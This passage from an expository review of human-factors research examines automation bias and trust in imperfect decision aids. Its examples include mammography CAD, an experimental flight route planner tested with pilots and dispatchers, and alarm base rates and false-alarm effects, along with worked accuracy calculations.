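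Judging by the timing of the clicks, most of those 11 probably looked at the numbers without registering what they meant. While the aid was right, the students who would later miss its error spent as long on each reading as those who would catch it. When the diagnosis was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. Someone who noticed the conflict and then discounted it would probably have paused too, though a quick dismissal would produce the same timing as not noticing.

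On these figures, about 40 per cent of the commission errors came from incomplete checking and about 60 per cent from the other two routes, which the experiment could not cleanly separate. A second experiment in the same paper found signs of all three. The proportions vary with the setting. Manzey and colleagues note that in two earlier experiments with a similar task, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked fully. Those earlier results fit Skitka's conclusion better than the 40 per cent figure does.

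People also check less thoroughly when checking takes more effort. In the 2012 experiment, students opened nearly all the necessary readings when a diagnosis needed only two, and a somewhat smaller share when it needed three or four. The hardest diagnoses required students to operate part of the system and watch the result. Students with the most automated aid usually looked at the readings but often skipped that step.

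### Cancers that the computer did not mark

In breast cancer screening, readers, usually radiologists, examine X-rays and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on the images. The absence of a mark means only that the software found nothing suspicious there. A reader who treats it as evidence that the breast is healthy risks an error of omission.

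In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers the X-rays of 60 women, half of whom had cancer, along with the software's output. They chose the cases so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers, far more than usual. The results surprised them, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same X-rays without the software. The readers who had used the software found a significantly smaller share of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for the ones it had failed to mark correctly.

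Different people took part in the two halves of the study, and the researchers added the second half only after seeing the results of the first, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of readers. The mix of cases was also unusual, so the size of the effect can't be used to estimate the effect in an ordinary clinic. But a general difference in skill between the groups would not easily explain why the gap was widest where the software failed. Such a pattern would occur if readers took a missing mark as reassurance.

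"Overreliance" may be the wrong word for such a mistake. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term hides several mechanisms and encourages remedies, such as training, that address only some of them. Suppose a reader thinks that a faint shadow has a 30 per cent chance of being cancer. If the software marks 90 per cent of cancers and 20 per cent of harmless shadows, the lack of a mark lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. But if it marks only 30 per cent of cancers this faint, the chance falls only to about 27 per cent. A reader who knows only the overall figure could reason correctly and still dismiss a tumour, and being told to be more vigilant would not help much.

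The same software can also help one reader and hinder another. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* reports that a standard analysis of one CAD trial found no net effect on detection, but a second analysis found both positive and negative effects, depending on the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) set out this kind of analysis in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. The software helped less able readers with the easier cancers and hindered the most able readers with the harder ones. The analysis was exploratory, so the pattern still needed a test on new data.

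An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the software marks 80 of 100 cancers, mostly the easy ones. With its help, readers find half of the marked cancers they would have missed alone, but they also miss half of the unmarked cancers they would have found alone. A weaker reader working alone finds 66 of the marked cancers and 4 of the unmarked ones. With the software, this reader gains 7 and loses 2, for a net gain of five. A stronger reader working alone finds 78 of the marked cancers and 12 of the unmarked ones. With the software, this reader gains 1 and loses 6, for a net loss of five. A trial that averaged the two readers' results would show no effect.

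Even if the software leaves the number of detected cancers unchanged on average, it may help some patients and harm others. A woman whose tumour it fails to mark may be worse off than if it had not been used. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the designers' task as balancing a possible gain for some patients against damage to others.

### Attention as the common cause

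Parasuraman and Manzey built their 2010 model to explain both these errors and the missed failures in the monitoring experiments. In the model, a person's attitudes and the aid's record affect how inclined the person is to depend on it. Under a heavy workload, that inclination leads the person to check the underlying evidence less closely. This does no visible harm while the aid is right. When the aid is wrong, the person may miss a failure or make an omission or commission error, depending on what the aid was doing.

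The model also contains a feedback loop in which a long run without trouble makes a person more inclined to depend on the aid, and a failure that the person notices makes them less inclined to. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues partly supports this, but a failure had a stronger effect than experience of the aid working reliably.

Attention here includes how deeply a person processes information as well as where they look. The 11 students who opened every necessary reading had looked at the evidence, but they seem to have processed it too shallowly to notice the conflict. Someone who notices the conflict, thinks about it and still sides with the aid is harder to explain with the model, because that person paid attention but judged badly. The model also includes so many personal, situational and technical influences that it can be made to fit most results after the fact. *Complacency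 and bias in human use of automation* accurately presents it as a framework to guide research.

According to the review, automation bias also affects experts, not only novices. The false engine fire test supports this, although it had no comparison group without the alerting system. Manzey and colleagues describe a better-controlled study by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots dealt with simulated icing on the wing or tail. Accurate aids helped them make more correct decisions. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than pilots with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice.

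Experts and novices can differ in how vulnerable they are. When pilots and students backed up an automated gauge monitor, the experienced pilots' performance fell less than the students' did. In a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice. But experts can also lose more, as in the CAD reanalysis, because they would have found more of the difficult cancers without help.

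The review's other strong claim is that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The evidence supports this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Skitka's most successful training cut commission errors by about a third, but students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. In Manzey's study, 18 of 42 students accepted a wrong diagnosis after being explicitly warned to check. But in the earlier life-support experiments, people who had seen the aid fail during practice were less inclined to accept its diagnoses without adequate checks.

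## How an early suggestion from a flawed aid changes expert reasoning

The students who ran the simulated spacecraft could check a diagnosis against readings that showed whether it was right. A flight plan is harder to check, because no display shows whether a storm will grow over the next hour. Pilots have to judge that risk from experience. The 30 pilots who tried the route planner of Layton and colleagues had between 1,200 and 28,000 hours of commercial flying. The experiment tested whether they still used what they knew about storms when the computer offered a finished route.

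### One planner in three versions

The software ran on two screens. One showed a zoomable map of the United States with the aircraft, its planned route and any weather the pilot chose to add, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other broke a route into its legs and compared arrival time and remaining fuel for up to four routes.

The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the aid. The sketching group built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out the altitudes, times and fuel. The request group could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them. The automatic group had both tools, and the computer also showed them a route as soon as each case began. This route used the strictest limits, no turbulence and no rain. The experimenter told these pilots that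 they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

After about an hour and a half of training, every pilot worked through the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud. Each flight had storms ahead. In a debriefing, the researchers asked the pilots to judge the full range of solutions, including those they had not considered during the test (Smith and McCoy, 1991, *Enroute Flight Planning*).

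The table shows how many pilots in each group chose the computer's route, or went the way it recommended.

| Choice | Sketching (of 10) | Request (of 10) | Automatic (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the computer's exact route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: north of the storm, the faster side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: north of the storm, slightly faster | 5 | 5 | 7 |

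In every case, the automatic group followed the computer at least as often as the other groups did. Following it saved fuel in Case 2 but could have been dangerous in Case 3.

### Looking at a storm up close

In Case 1, the aircraft was flying from the Portland area to Northbrook, near Chicago. A solid line of thunderstorms reached 37,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. All 30 pilots went around the northern end.

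Part of the gap between two pilots and nine arises because many slightly different paths lead around a storm, so a pilot who draws one by hand will seldom match the computer's exactly. It is more telling that six of the ten sketchers chose a path that stayed farther from the storm than the computer's did. At most one pilot in each of the other groups could have done so, since nine of the ten took the computer's route.

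The think-aloud records suggest why. At a navigation point in South Dakota, the sketchers had to decide whether to continue east or start turning south towards Chicago. They zoomed in on the map to choose the next leg and saw that the southern turn passed close to the forecast storm. This made them wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One considered what to do "if the system moved further north", and another looked at how much farther north the aircraft could go.

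Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the search tool never looked closely at that choice. They judged the finished route on the national map, where it passed neatly around the storm. Half of the automatic group did not display the airways that the route followed, though every sketcher had to use them. One pilot in the request group checked the computer's figures, saw a shorter flight with plenty of fuel left on arrival, and selected the route.

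The computer's route was still reasonable in this case, and more economical than some of the alternatives. Two sketchers left their original path later than they should have and used more fuel as a result. Case 1 therefore shows that the finished route changed how pilots reasoned, but not that it led them to a bad decision.

### When the suggestion helped

Case 2 was a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, with storms directly ahead. The southern storm looked smaller, which made a southern detour tempting, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketchers chose southern routes, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

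Eight of the sketchers drew routes on both sides of the storm, compared with four pilots in the automatic group. But three sketchers never opened the winds display, so they did not know about the headwinds. Some pilots also could not interpret the wind charts correctly.

Pilots in the request group looked at the winds even less, with only three of the ten opening that display. Nine still took the faster side because the computer's route already went that way. An observer judging only how carefully the pilots worked would have preferred the sketchers, who did worse. Their extra exploration was of limited use without the one fact that separated the two routes.

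### Rejecting the alternative and keeping the suggestion

In Case 3, the software recommended a path between two severe storms over Texas for a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio. The storms were scattered over a wide area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. The software chose this eastern route when the limits were set to no turbulence and no rain, but it chose a better route to the west if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain.

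At least three of the four pilots in the automatic group who chose the eastern route must have considered an alternative, because nine of the ten pilots in that group explored routes on more than one side of the weather. Only five sketchers and three pilots in the request group explored as widely. The automatic group may have had a head start on this measure because the computer had drawn one of the routes for them, but they had clearly done more than accept its suggestion.

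One of the four compared the eastern route with his original plan before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected the western route and took the eastern one. In the debriefing, he said he preferred the western route.

Several pilots in the automatic group followed the same pattern, which Layton and colleagues identify as *elimination by aspects*, a strategy that the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972. A person using it discards an option that fails on one important criterion, without weighing that failure against the option's advantages. The strategy saves effort and often works. Here, the pilots rejected the western route because of turbulence, which left only the computer's suggestion. They showed no sign of considering whether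 the storms on either side of the eastern route might grow.

Turbulence was also a poor test for comparing these two routes. The computer had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence, so the eastern route was almost certain to pass. Its weakness was that the forecast might be wrong, which checking against the same forecast could not reveal.

A pilot in the request group handled the same problem better because he tried to solve the turbulence instead of treating it as a reason to stop, as the other pilot had. He asked for a route with no turbulence or rain, received the eastern one, and then sketched a western route of his own. It also ran into moderate turbulence, so he raised the altitude on that leg to avoid it. He spent a long time comparing two versions of the western route against the developing weather, and chose one knowing he might have to change it later.

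### What went wrong without a suggestion

The sketcher who chose the eastern route used a similar strategy, one leg at a time. Near Pueblo, Colorado, he turned towards Amarillo because that kept him farther from a storm to the west. He chose the next point from Amarillo in the same way, and ended up going between the two severe storms. He never compared the whole route with a western one. In the debriefing, he too said that the western route was clearly better.

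He had also made his first choice from the wrong map. The storms that put him off going west were on the forecast map but not on the current weather map, which was the right one to use for a leg so early in the flight. Some other pilots made the same mistake, apparently without noticing which map they were using.

Zooming in on each leg had encouraged caution in Case 1, but in Case 3 it helped hide the larger pattern from this pilot. Other sketchers struggled to find any satisfactory route. Two made six attempts each, and one flew all the way around the eastern side of the weather, using 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required. Most sketchers kept out of the gap between the storms, but sketching did not help them find an efficient way to do so.

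### How much four pilots against one can prove

In their longer report for NASA, Smith and colleagues wrote that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route. They based this on four of ten pilots accepting it in the automatic group, compared with one of ten in the sketching group.

If the design made no difference, five of these 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route whichever version they used. Random assignment alone would split those five at least as unevenly as four to one about 30 per cent of the time, according to a two-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. The contrast is therefore not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

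This result also does not suggest that the effect is absent, because the groups were too small to detect it reliably. If the true rates were 10 and 40 per cent, an experiment with ten pilots in each group would reach significance on this test only about 15 per cent of the time.

The other cases make a real effect more plausible. The groups' choices differed significantly in Cases 1 and 2, and the recorded reasoning in Case 1 suggests the same neglect of uncertainty that would make the eastern route attractive. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a finished route changes what pilots think about, but the evidence that it leads more of them into danger is only suggestive, because it depends on a handful of people in a single case.

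It is also unclear how much the timing of the suggestion mattered. The automatic group received a route before they started, while the request group had to ask for one. The two groups' results in Case 3 were almost the same, four against three. But some pilots in the request group asked for a route after only a brief look at the weather, so they may have started from the computer's answer too.

An earlier count makes this comparison harder to interpret. In December 1991, with most of the pilots tested, Smith and McCoy reported that 1 of 7 sketchers, 0 of 9 pilots in the request group and 4 of 10 in the automatic group had chosen the eastern route. Those figures make an unrequested suggestion look much riskier than a requested one. Testing one more pilot could not have turned 0 of 9 into the 3 of 10 published in 1994, so the researchers probably changed how they classified some of the routes,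 though the 1994 paper does not mention a change.

Two features of the procedure also limit the result. Every pilot saw Case 3 after two cases in which the computer's advice had been sound, so that recent record may explain some of the computer's influence. The pilots also only chose a plan, whereas in a real flight they could have changed course as the storms developed, with help from air traffic control and their airline's ground staff.

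In the debriefing, the four pilots called the eastern route a very poor choice, so it is unlikely that they had just disagreed with the researchers about storms. Like the pilots who shut down an engine because of a single fire message, they had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. However, the debriefing made that knowledge easier to use by showing all the options side by side, and being asked to reconsider a choice may suggest that something was wrong with it.

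### The same four flights with dispatchers

Pilots share route planning with airline dispatchers, who work on the ground. Layton, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers, about nine for each version, using the same software and procedure (*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, 1993).

In a 1997 paper, Smith and colleagues combined the two studies, which included 57 professionals in total. They concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's own work on a problem can significantly affect their decision. The suggestion influenced both how the professionals assessed the situation and how they judged the alternatives. The effect goes beyond giving too much weight to a computer's opinion, because someone who has misread the situation may weigh every option carefully and still choose badly.

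The dispatchers' results make it less likely that the effect is limited to pilots. They are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs across different kinds of problem, because the dispatchers worked on the same four flights. The conclusion about bad advice still depends heavily on one pattern of storms over Texas.

### Why "overreliance" explains so little

The four pilots overrelied on the computer in the ordinary sense that they depended on it more than its advice in that case deserved. Layton and colleagues accept that the result could be called overreliance, but they say the label is too shallow to explain it or to guide a designer.

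One of their reasons is that the word suggests blind acceptance, which does not fit people who had generated and examined other routes. Another is that the effect depended on the details of the case. The same version of the software that led four pilots to a poor route in Case 3 led all ten to the better side of the storm in Case 2. A general tendency to trust the computer too much cannot explain why a particular display makes a certain fact easy to overlook.

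In the researchers' explanation of Case 1, sketching forced pilots to plan one leg at a time. Planning the leg after South Dakota made them zoom in, and the closer view led them to question the forecast. If this is right, designers could restore some of that doubt by making pilots look closely at each leg of a finished route, without changing how much they trust the computer. Telling pilots to trust it less might achieve little, because the warning would not direct them to the leg with the problem. In research on mammography, Alberdi objected to the word "complacency" on similar grounds.

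However, all three versions had the same map, so the automatic group could have zoomed in. They may not have done so because the task no longer required it, as the researchers propose, or because they trusted the computer's route enough not to bother. Layton and colleagues did not measure trust or test a version that showed a finished route and also required a close look at every leg, so trust and the design of the display could both have contributed.

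Think-aloud records also have limits, because a pilot may consider something without mentioning it, especially when a finished route leaves less to talk through. The sketchers talked about the forecast being wrong and most of the others did not, but some of those others may still have considered it. The difference in the routes they chose is some evidence that their reasoning differed too.

Case 4 raises a different problem for the label. An isolated storm near Dallas blocked a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The northern route was about three minutes shorter and used about 2 per cent less fuel, but the storm was moving slowly northeast, and pilots commonly prefer to pass upwind of a storm. The computer suggested the northern route, and seven pilots in the automatic group took it, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that was not significant. Ten of the 30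 pilots chose the longer southern route for more safety.

Reasonable pilots can disagree about that trade, so nobody can say how many of the seven relied on the computer too much. The suggestion might have moved one or two of them away from the margin of safety they would have chosen on their own. Counting wrong decisions would miss this effect, since none of the routes was wrong.

### What a designer cannot put on a list

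Smith and McCoy describe four ways a designer can produce a fallible aid. The designer may not think of a situation that later occurs, or may think of it but fail to work out how the software will respond. The designer may also build a program with known limitations because of a lack of time, money or suitable technology. Or the designer may know the right method but make a slip in writing it down.

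The weakness in Case 3 was a known limitation, and the researchers chose the weather to expose it. The result in Case 1 surprised them. Before the experiment, they had predicted that pilots who received automatic suggestions would think less about uncertainty, but they had not realised that this applied to the storm in Case 1, and they had not expected the sketchers to tend to stay farther north. They admit in their paper that, as designers, they had made the same oversight as the pilots in the automatic group.

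They had studied the task in detail, built the software and chosen the cases themselves. If they could miss this in one of only four scenarios, a designer of a working system will miss much more. Testing helps with the situations that somebody thinks to include, but a designer cannot list the ones nobody has foreseen.

This also makes it hard to decide whether an aid is worth having. Smith and McCoy recommend comparing the expected value of alternative designs, and the pilots' results can roughly illustrate how. In Case 2, automatic suggestions kept four pilots in ten from wasting 3 per cent of their fuel, an average saving of 1.2 per cent per flight. In Case 3, they may have led an extra three in ten to choose a dangerous route. If there were 1,000 flights like Case 2 for every one like Case 3, the suggestions would save as much fuel as 12 flights use, but would lead to an average of 0.3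 extra dangerous choices. They would be worth having if the average dangerous choice did less harm than wasting the fuel for 40 flights.

An airline could estimate the ratio of 1,000 to 1 from weather records because it knows that the software has trouble with volatile storms. It couldn't do this for a weakness that nobody has recognised, because it wouldn't know which cases to count, but it would still see the savings in its accounts every month.

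The pilots' opinions would not have revealed the planner's brittleness either. They liked it, and one said, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." They had good reason, since every plan they chose in Cases 1, 2 and 4 was acceptable whichever version they used. Their praise reflected how the software usually performed, not the exceptional cases in which a brittle aid fails.

In the 1997 paper, Smith and colleagues call keeping a person in the loop the typical "safety valve" for a brittle system. In Case 3, this safeguard depended on pilots remembering how quickly Texas storms can grow. But a pilot who started from the computer's route saw a clear path on the map, along with figures for time, fuel and turbulence, all of which relied on the forecast being right. Before the experiment, the researchers had wondered whether such pilots would be drawn into the computer's "world", and some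 seem to have been. The software gave pilots several ways to evaluate the route without thinking about how the storms might change, even though it did not hide the storms.

A brittle aid can therefore weaken a person's judgement in the same situation in which its own advice fails. Both happen because whatever the designer left out of the software's model is usually missing from its displays and comparisons too. Users can still think of what is missing, but they have to do it without help from the aid. If the model was learned from data, even the designer may not know what it leaves out.

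Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could offer the best route on each side of a storm, so the pilot would have to compare them. They warned that pilots might then fixate on those routes and overlook a better one that the computer had missed. In blood banks, Smith's group later tried software that instead commented on a specialist's work as it progressed.

In 2017, about 25 years after the first reports on the planner, *Making Brittle Technologies Useful*, by Rayo, Smith and colleagues, outlined a panel discussion on how people perform when a system leaves its competence envelope, and how to design for those occasions. The panel included Kathleen Mosier, who had studied the false engine fire, and Nadine Sarter, who had studied the icing aids. The panel treated the person and the technology as one joint system, whose performance depends on how the two work together. On that view,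 the route planner had to be tested with pilots to learn how many would choose to fly the bad route over Texas, even though a test of the software alone could have found that route.

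## Error rates, false alarms and when relying on an aid is rational

The route planner proposed a complete plan, and pilots had to judge how good it was. Many decision aids are simpler. A collision warning, for example, either sounds or stays silent. With an aid like this, we can calculate how much weight to give an alarm.

An aid that warns of danger can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A *hit* is an alarm when there is danger, and a *correct rejection* is silence when there is none. A *miss* is silence when there is danger, and a *false alarm* is an alarm when there is none. The alarm usually depends on a continuous quantity, such as the predicted distance between two aircraft, and the designer chooses the *threshold* at which it sounds. A cautious setting catches more real dangers but produces more false alarms, and a stricter setting does the reverse. Reducing both errors at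 once requires better data or a better way of analysing it.

### How often an alarm is true

Suppose an aid looks for a condition that is present in 1 per cent of cases. This share is the *base rate*. The aid sounds in 95 per cent of the cases where the condition is present (its sensitivity) and in 5 per cent of those where it is absent (its false-alarm rate). In 10,000 cases, the average result would be:

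| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 per cent, are true. False alarms outnumber hits because there are 99 times as many chances for a false alarm as for a hit. When the aid gives no alarm, it is correct 99.95 per cent of the time. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is true is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

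Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, notes that hazards are usually rare in the real world and that researchers make them more common in experiments. In an experiment where half of all cases had the condition, 95 per cent of the same aid's alarms would be true.

People find this calculation hard, even when it is part of their job. Schuler describes a 1998 study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems and asked how likely a disease was after a positive test. The physicians got the answer right in 10 per cent of cases when the information was stated as probabilities, and in 46 per cent when the same information was stated as counts of patients, as in the table above.

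A designer could make the alarms more believable by raising the threshold. If this cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent and the sensitivity to 80 per cent, there would be 80 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about 45 per cent of alarms would be true. But the aid would miss 20 cases in 10,000 instead of 5.

### Why people stop answering alarms

With the original aid, a person who answers every alarm responds to about five false alarms for each real case. Answering is still worthwhile on average if it takes 1 unit of effort and prevents a loss of more than about 6 units whenever the alarm is true. A busy person has more reason to ignore an alarm than an idle person does, because answering it means neglecting other work.

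Schuler reports that in a 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues, just under a tenth of participants ignored all alarms when 25 per cent were true and answered all of them when 75 per cent were true. Other people often match their responses to the odds, answering about 70 per cent of alarms if 70 per cent are true. If missing a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one, and nothing distinguishes the two kinds of alarm, it would be better to answer every alarm. That gives the right response 70 per cent of the time, while matching gives it 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time.

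People can also be too slow to stop relying on a bad alarm. In Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), students in a simulated production task partly adjusted to how valid a warning was but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment.

People ignore far fewer alarms when they can check them. In four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, published in 2014, participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which 10 to 90 per cent of alarms were true. Schuler recounts that when participants could not check an alarm, many ignored the less reliable ones. When they could, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But they started ignoring alarms again when the researchers made their other task more demanding. An organisation that blames staff for ignoring alarms should therefore find out whether they have the means and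 time to check them.

### Responding to alarms and relaxing during silence

An alarm system also affects people when it is silent, because they can turn their attention to something else. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer developed the distinction between *compliance*, which is acting on an alarm, and *reliance*, which is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. This meaning of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one.

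Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), explain that, in principle, a person's readiness to act on an alarm should depend on how often alarms are true, while their readiness to relax when there is no alarm should depend on how often silence means nothing is wrong. An ideal user of the aid in the table would treat each alarm with some doubt and hardly think about the condition the rest of the time.

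Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students steered with a joystick while checking whether a deliberately hard-to-read gauge had left a safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 60 per cent of trials. One of the imperfect aids caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

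As predicted, students with the miss-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid but responded just as fast when the aid sounded, in about 0.4 seconds. They presumably steered worse because they were watching the gauge for failures that the aid might not flag.

False alarms hurt performance more. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.9 seconds for students who had to notice the same failures without an aid. They also accepted about a third of the false alarms. More surprisingly, they steered worse than the unaided students before any alarm had sounded, although their aid never missed a failure and they could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded.

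One possible reason is that false alarms are easy to notice, so people come to regard the whole system as unreliable. Another is that this aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. A student who expected an alarm within seconds might have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the alarm faster. Dixon and colleagues considered this too, but pointed out that these students were slower to decide.

Earlier studies had found weaker signs of the same pattern. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked people's eyes during simulated drone flights. An aid with many false alarms made them look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

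Wiczorek and colleagues made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, and before each image a red cue indicated that the digit was present or a green cue indicated that it was absent. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right. In two groups, green cues were correct 90 per cent of the time, but red cues were correct 95 per cent of the time for one group and 75 per cent for the other. The students with the less accurate red cues made no measurable use of the green ones. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no such effect on how people used the red ones.

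The greater visibility of false alarms cannot easily explain this result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them stop relaxing. Whatever the cause, false alarms can remove the main benefit of a quiet system, which is that people can attend to something else.

There is good evidence that false alarms affect both responses, but whether they do more harm than misses seems to depend on the task. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots watched for traffic conflicts while doing a tracking task. Schuler reports that they did both tasks better with an aid that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. Gérard and Manzey found in 2010 that a few extra misses changed people's behaviour more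 than a much larger increase in false alarms.

### Is there a minimum accuracy?

In a 2007 synthesis, *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon tried to determine how bad an aid has to be to leave people worse off than no aid. *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), describes Wickens and Dixon's method.

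Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies. In each study, people could see the raw data, knew that the aid was imperfect, and were compared with people who had no aid. A comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference, with scores of 2 and −2 for a few more extreme cases. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all cases it got right. The line crossed zero at 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77 per cent. Below that point, an aid was more likely to worsen performance than improve it.

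Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis to help decide whether an aid that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough for controllers' radar displays. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, because statistical significance depends partly on the number of participants. Their line crossed zero at 65 per cent, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval of 39 to 72 per cent was too wide for a design standard.

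The crossing point also depended entirely on two of the 12 studies, the only two in which an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, in which people had several things to do at once.

Aids of similar accuracy had opposite effects in different tasks. In a simple visual search, an aid that was right 67 per cent of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations. In simulated drone flights, aids that were right 64 per cent of the time worsened performance by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. In another search task, an aid helped a great deal even though only 23 per cent of its alarms were true.

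Another problem is that accuracy depends on which cases are counted. The aircraft-conflict aid gives no alert for most pairs of aircraft, because most are never near each other. When Rein and colleagues counted every correct non-alert in their data, the aid's accuracy was well above 65 per cent. When they counted none of them, it fell below the lower bound of the confidence interval. An engineer could therefore make an aid pass or fail a 70 per cent rule by changing which easy cases to count.

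### The accuracy of a person and an aid together

A general figure of 70 per cent also leaves out how good the person is and what they do with the advice. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the aid is right. The person wrongly overrules a share *w* of the right advice, so the pair gets *a*(1 − *w*) of all cases right by following the aid. The aid is wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*, and the person corrects a share *d* of these errors, which adds (1 − *a*)*d*. The pair's accuracy is therefore:

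*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and the person using it overrules 2 per cent of its right advice and corrects 30 per cent of its wrong advice. Together they are right 94.6 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.946), slightly less often than the aid alone. Overruling right advice loses 1.9 cases in 100, while correcting wrong advice gains only 1.5. Because right advice is 19 times as common as wrong advice, the person improves on this aid only if their rate of correction is more than 19 times their rate of wrongful overruling.

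The formula treats all errors as equally serious. A hospital might happily accept two extra minor errors if the doctor's corrections prevented one death.

Suppose that conditions change and the aid's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, but the person keeps treating its advice as before. The pair scores 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.708. If this person would score 0.85 alone, the aid, which used to help, now lowers their score by about 0.14. With these habits, the person would do better without the aid once its accuracy fell below about 81 per cent. Someone with the same habits who would score 0.70 alone would benefit from the aid until its accuracy fell to about 59 per cent. This is another reason not to expect one minimum accuracy to hold for every user.

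The image-search experiment shows that a person using an aid can do worse than the aid alone, since both groups of students would have scored higher by simply following their cues. The better cues were right on about 92 per cent of trials. In the last block of trials, students with these cues distinguished targets about as well as someone who is right 88 per cent of the time, assuming misses and false alarms are balanced. The equivalent figure was 72 per cent in the previous block, when they had no cues. The weaker cues were right about 81 per cent of the time, but students did about equally well with and without them, at 77 and 76 per cent.

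McCarley (2020) found the same underuse when people had a fairly sensitive aid that also gave an estimate of its certainty. They combined its judgement with their own much less efficiently than two human partners combine theirs. A campaign to make people more sceptical could therefore make the person and the aid perform worse together.

### What calibrated trust has to track

In the example where the aid's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, a person with calibrated trust would follow it less readily. If they ignored it and used their own judgement, their accuracy would return to 85 per cent. Lee and See use the term *temporal specificity* for how closely trust follows changes in what the system can do, whether a fault or a change in the situation causes them.

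When an aid's errors cluster, as the route planner's did in volatile storms, users need to know where it fails as well as its average accuracy. Suppose the aid gets 99 per cent of ordinary cases right but only 59 per cent of unusual ones. If 90 per cent of cases are ordinary, its average accuracy is 95 per cent. A person who scores 85 per cent on both kinds of case, and who knows only the aid's average, would do best to follow it every time. But if they followed it in ordinary cases and used their own judgement in unusual ones, they would be right 97.6 per cent of the time (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.976), with about half as many errors as the aid alone.

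This gain depends entirely on recognising the unusual cases. Lee and See describe research in which training improved air traffic controllers' trust in aids whose reliability varied with the situation. They also report that people will use an aid with a known fault if they can predict when the fault will matter. Some interfaces show the aid's confidence level for each case, but a brittle aid's confidence level may be just as high when it is wrong.

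### How trust falls and recovers

Without such information, people have to learn from experience. Much of the evidence that Lee and See review comes from simulated industrial plants, in which operators could leave a pump to an automatic controller or run it by hand. A fault lowered trust immediately and had smaller effects afterwards. Trust recovered gradually once the fault was gone. A mathematical model that included these delayed effects accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the automation.

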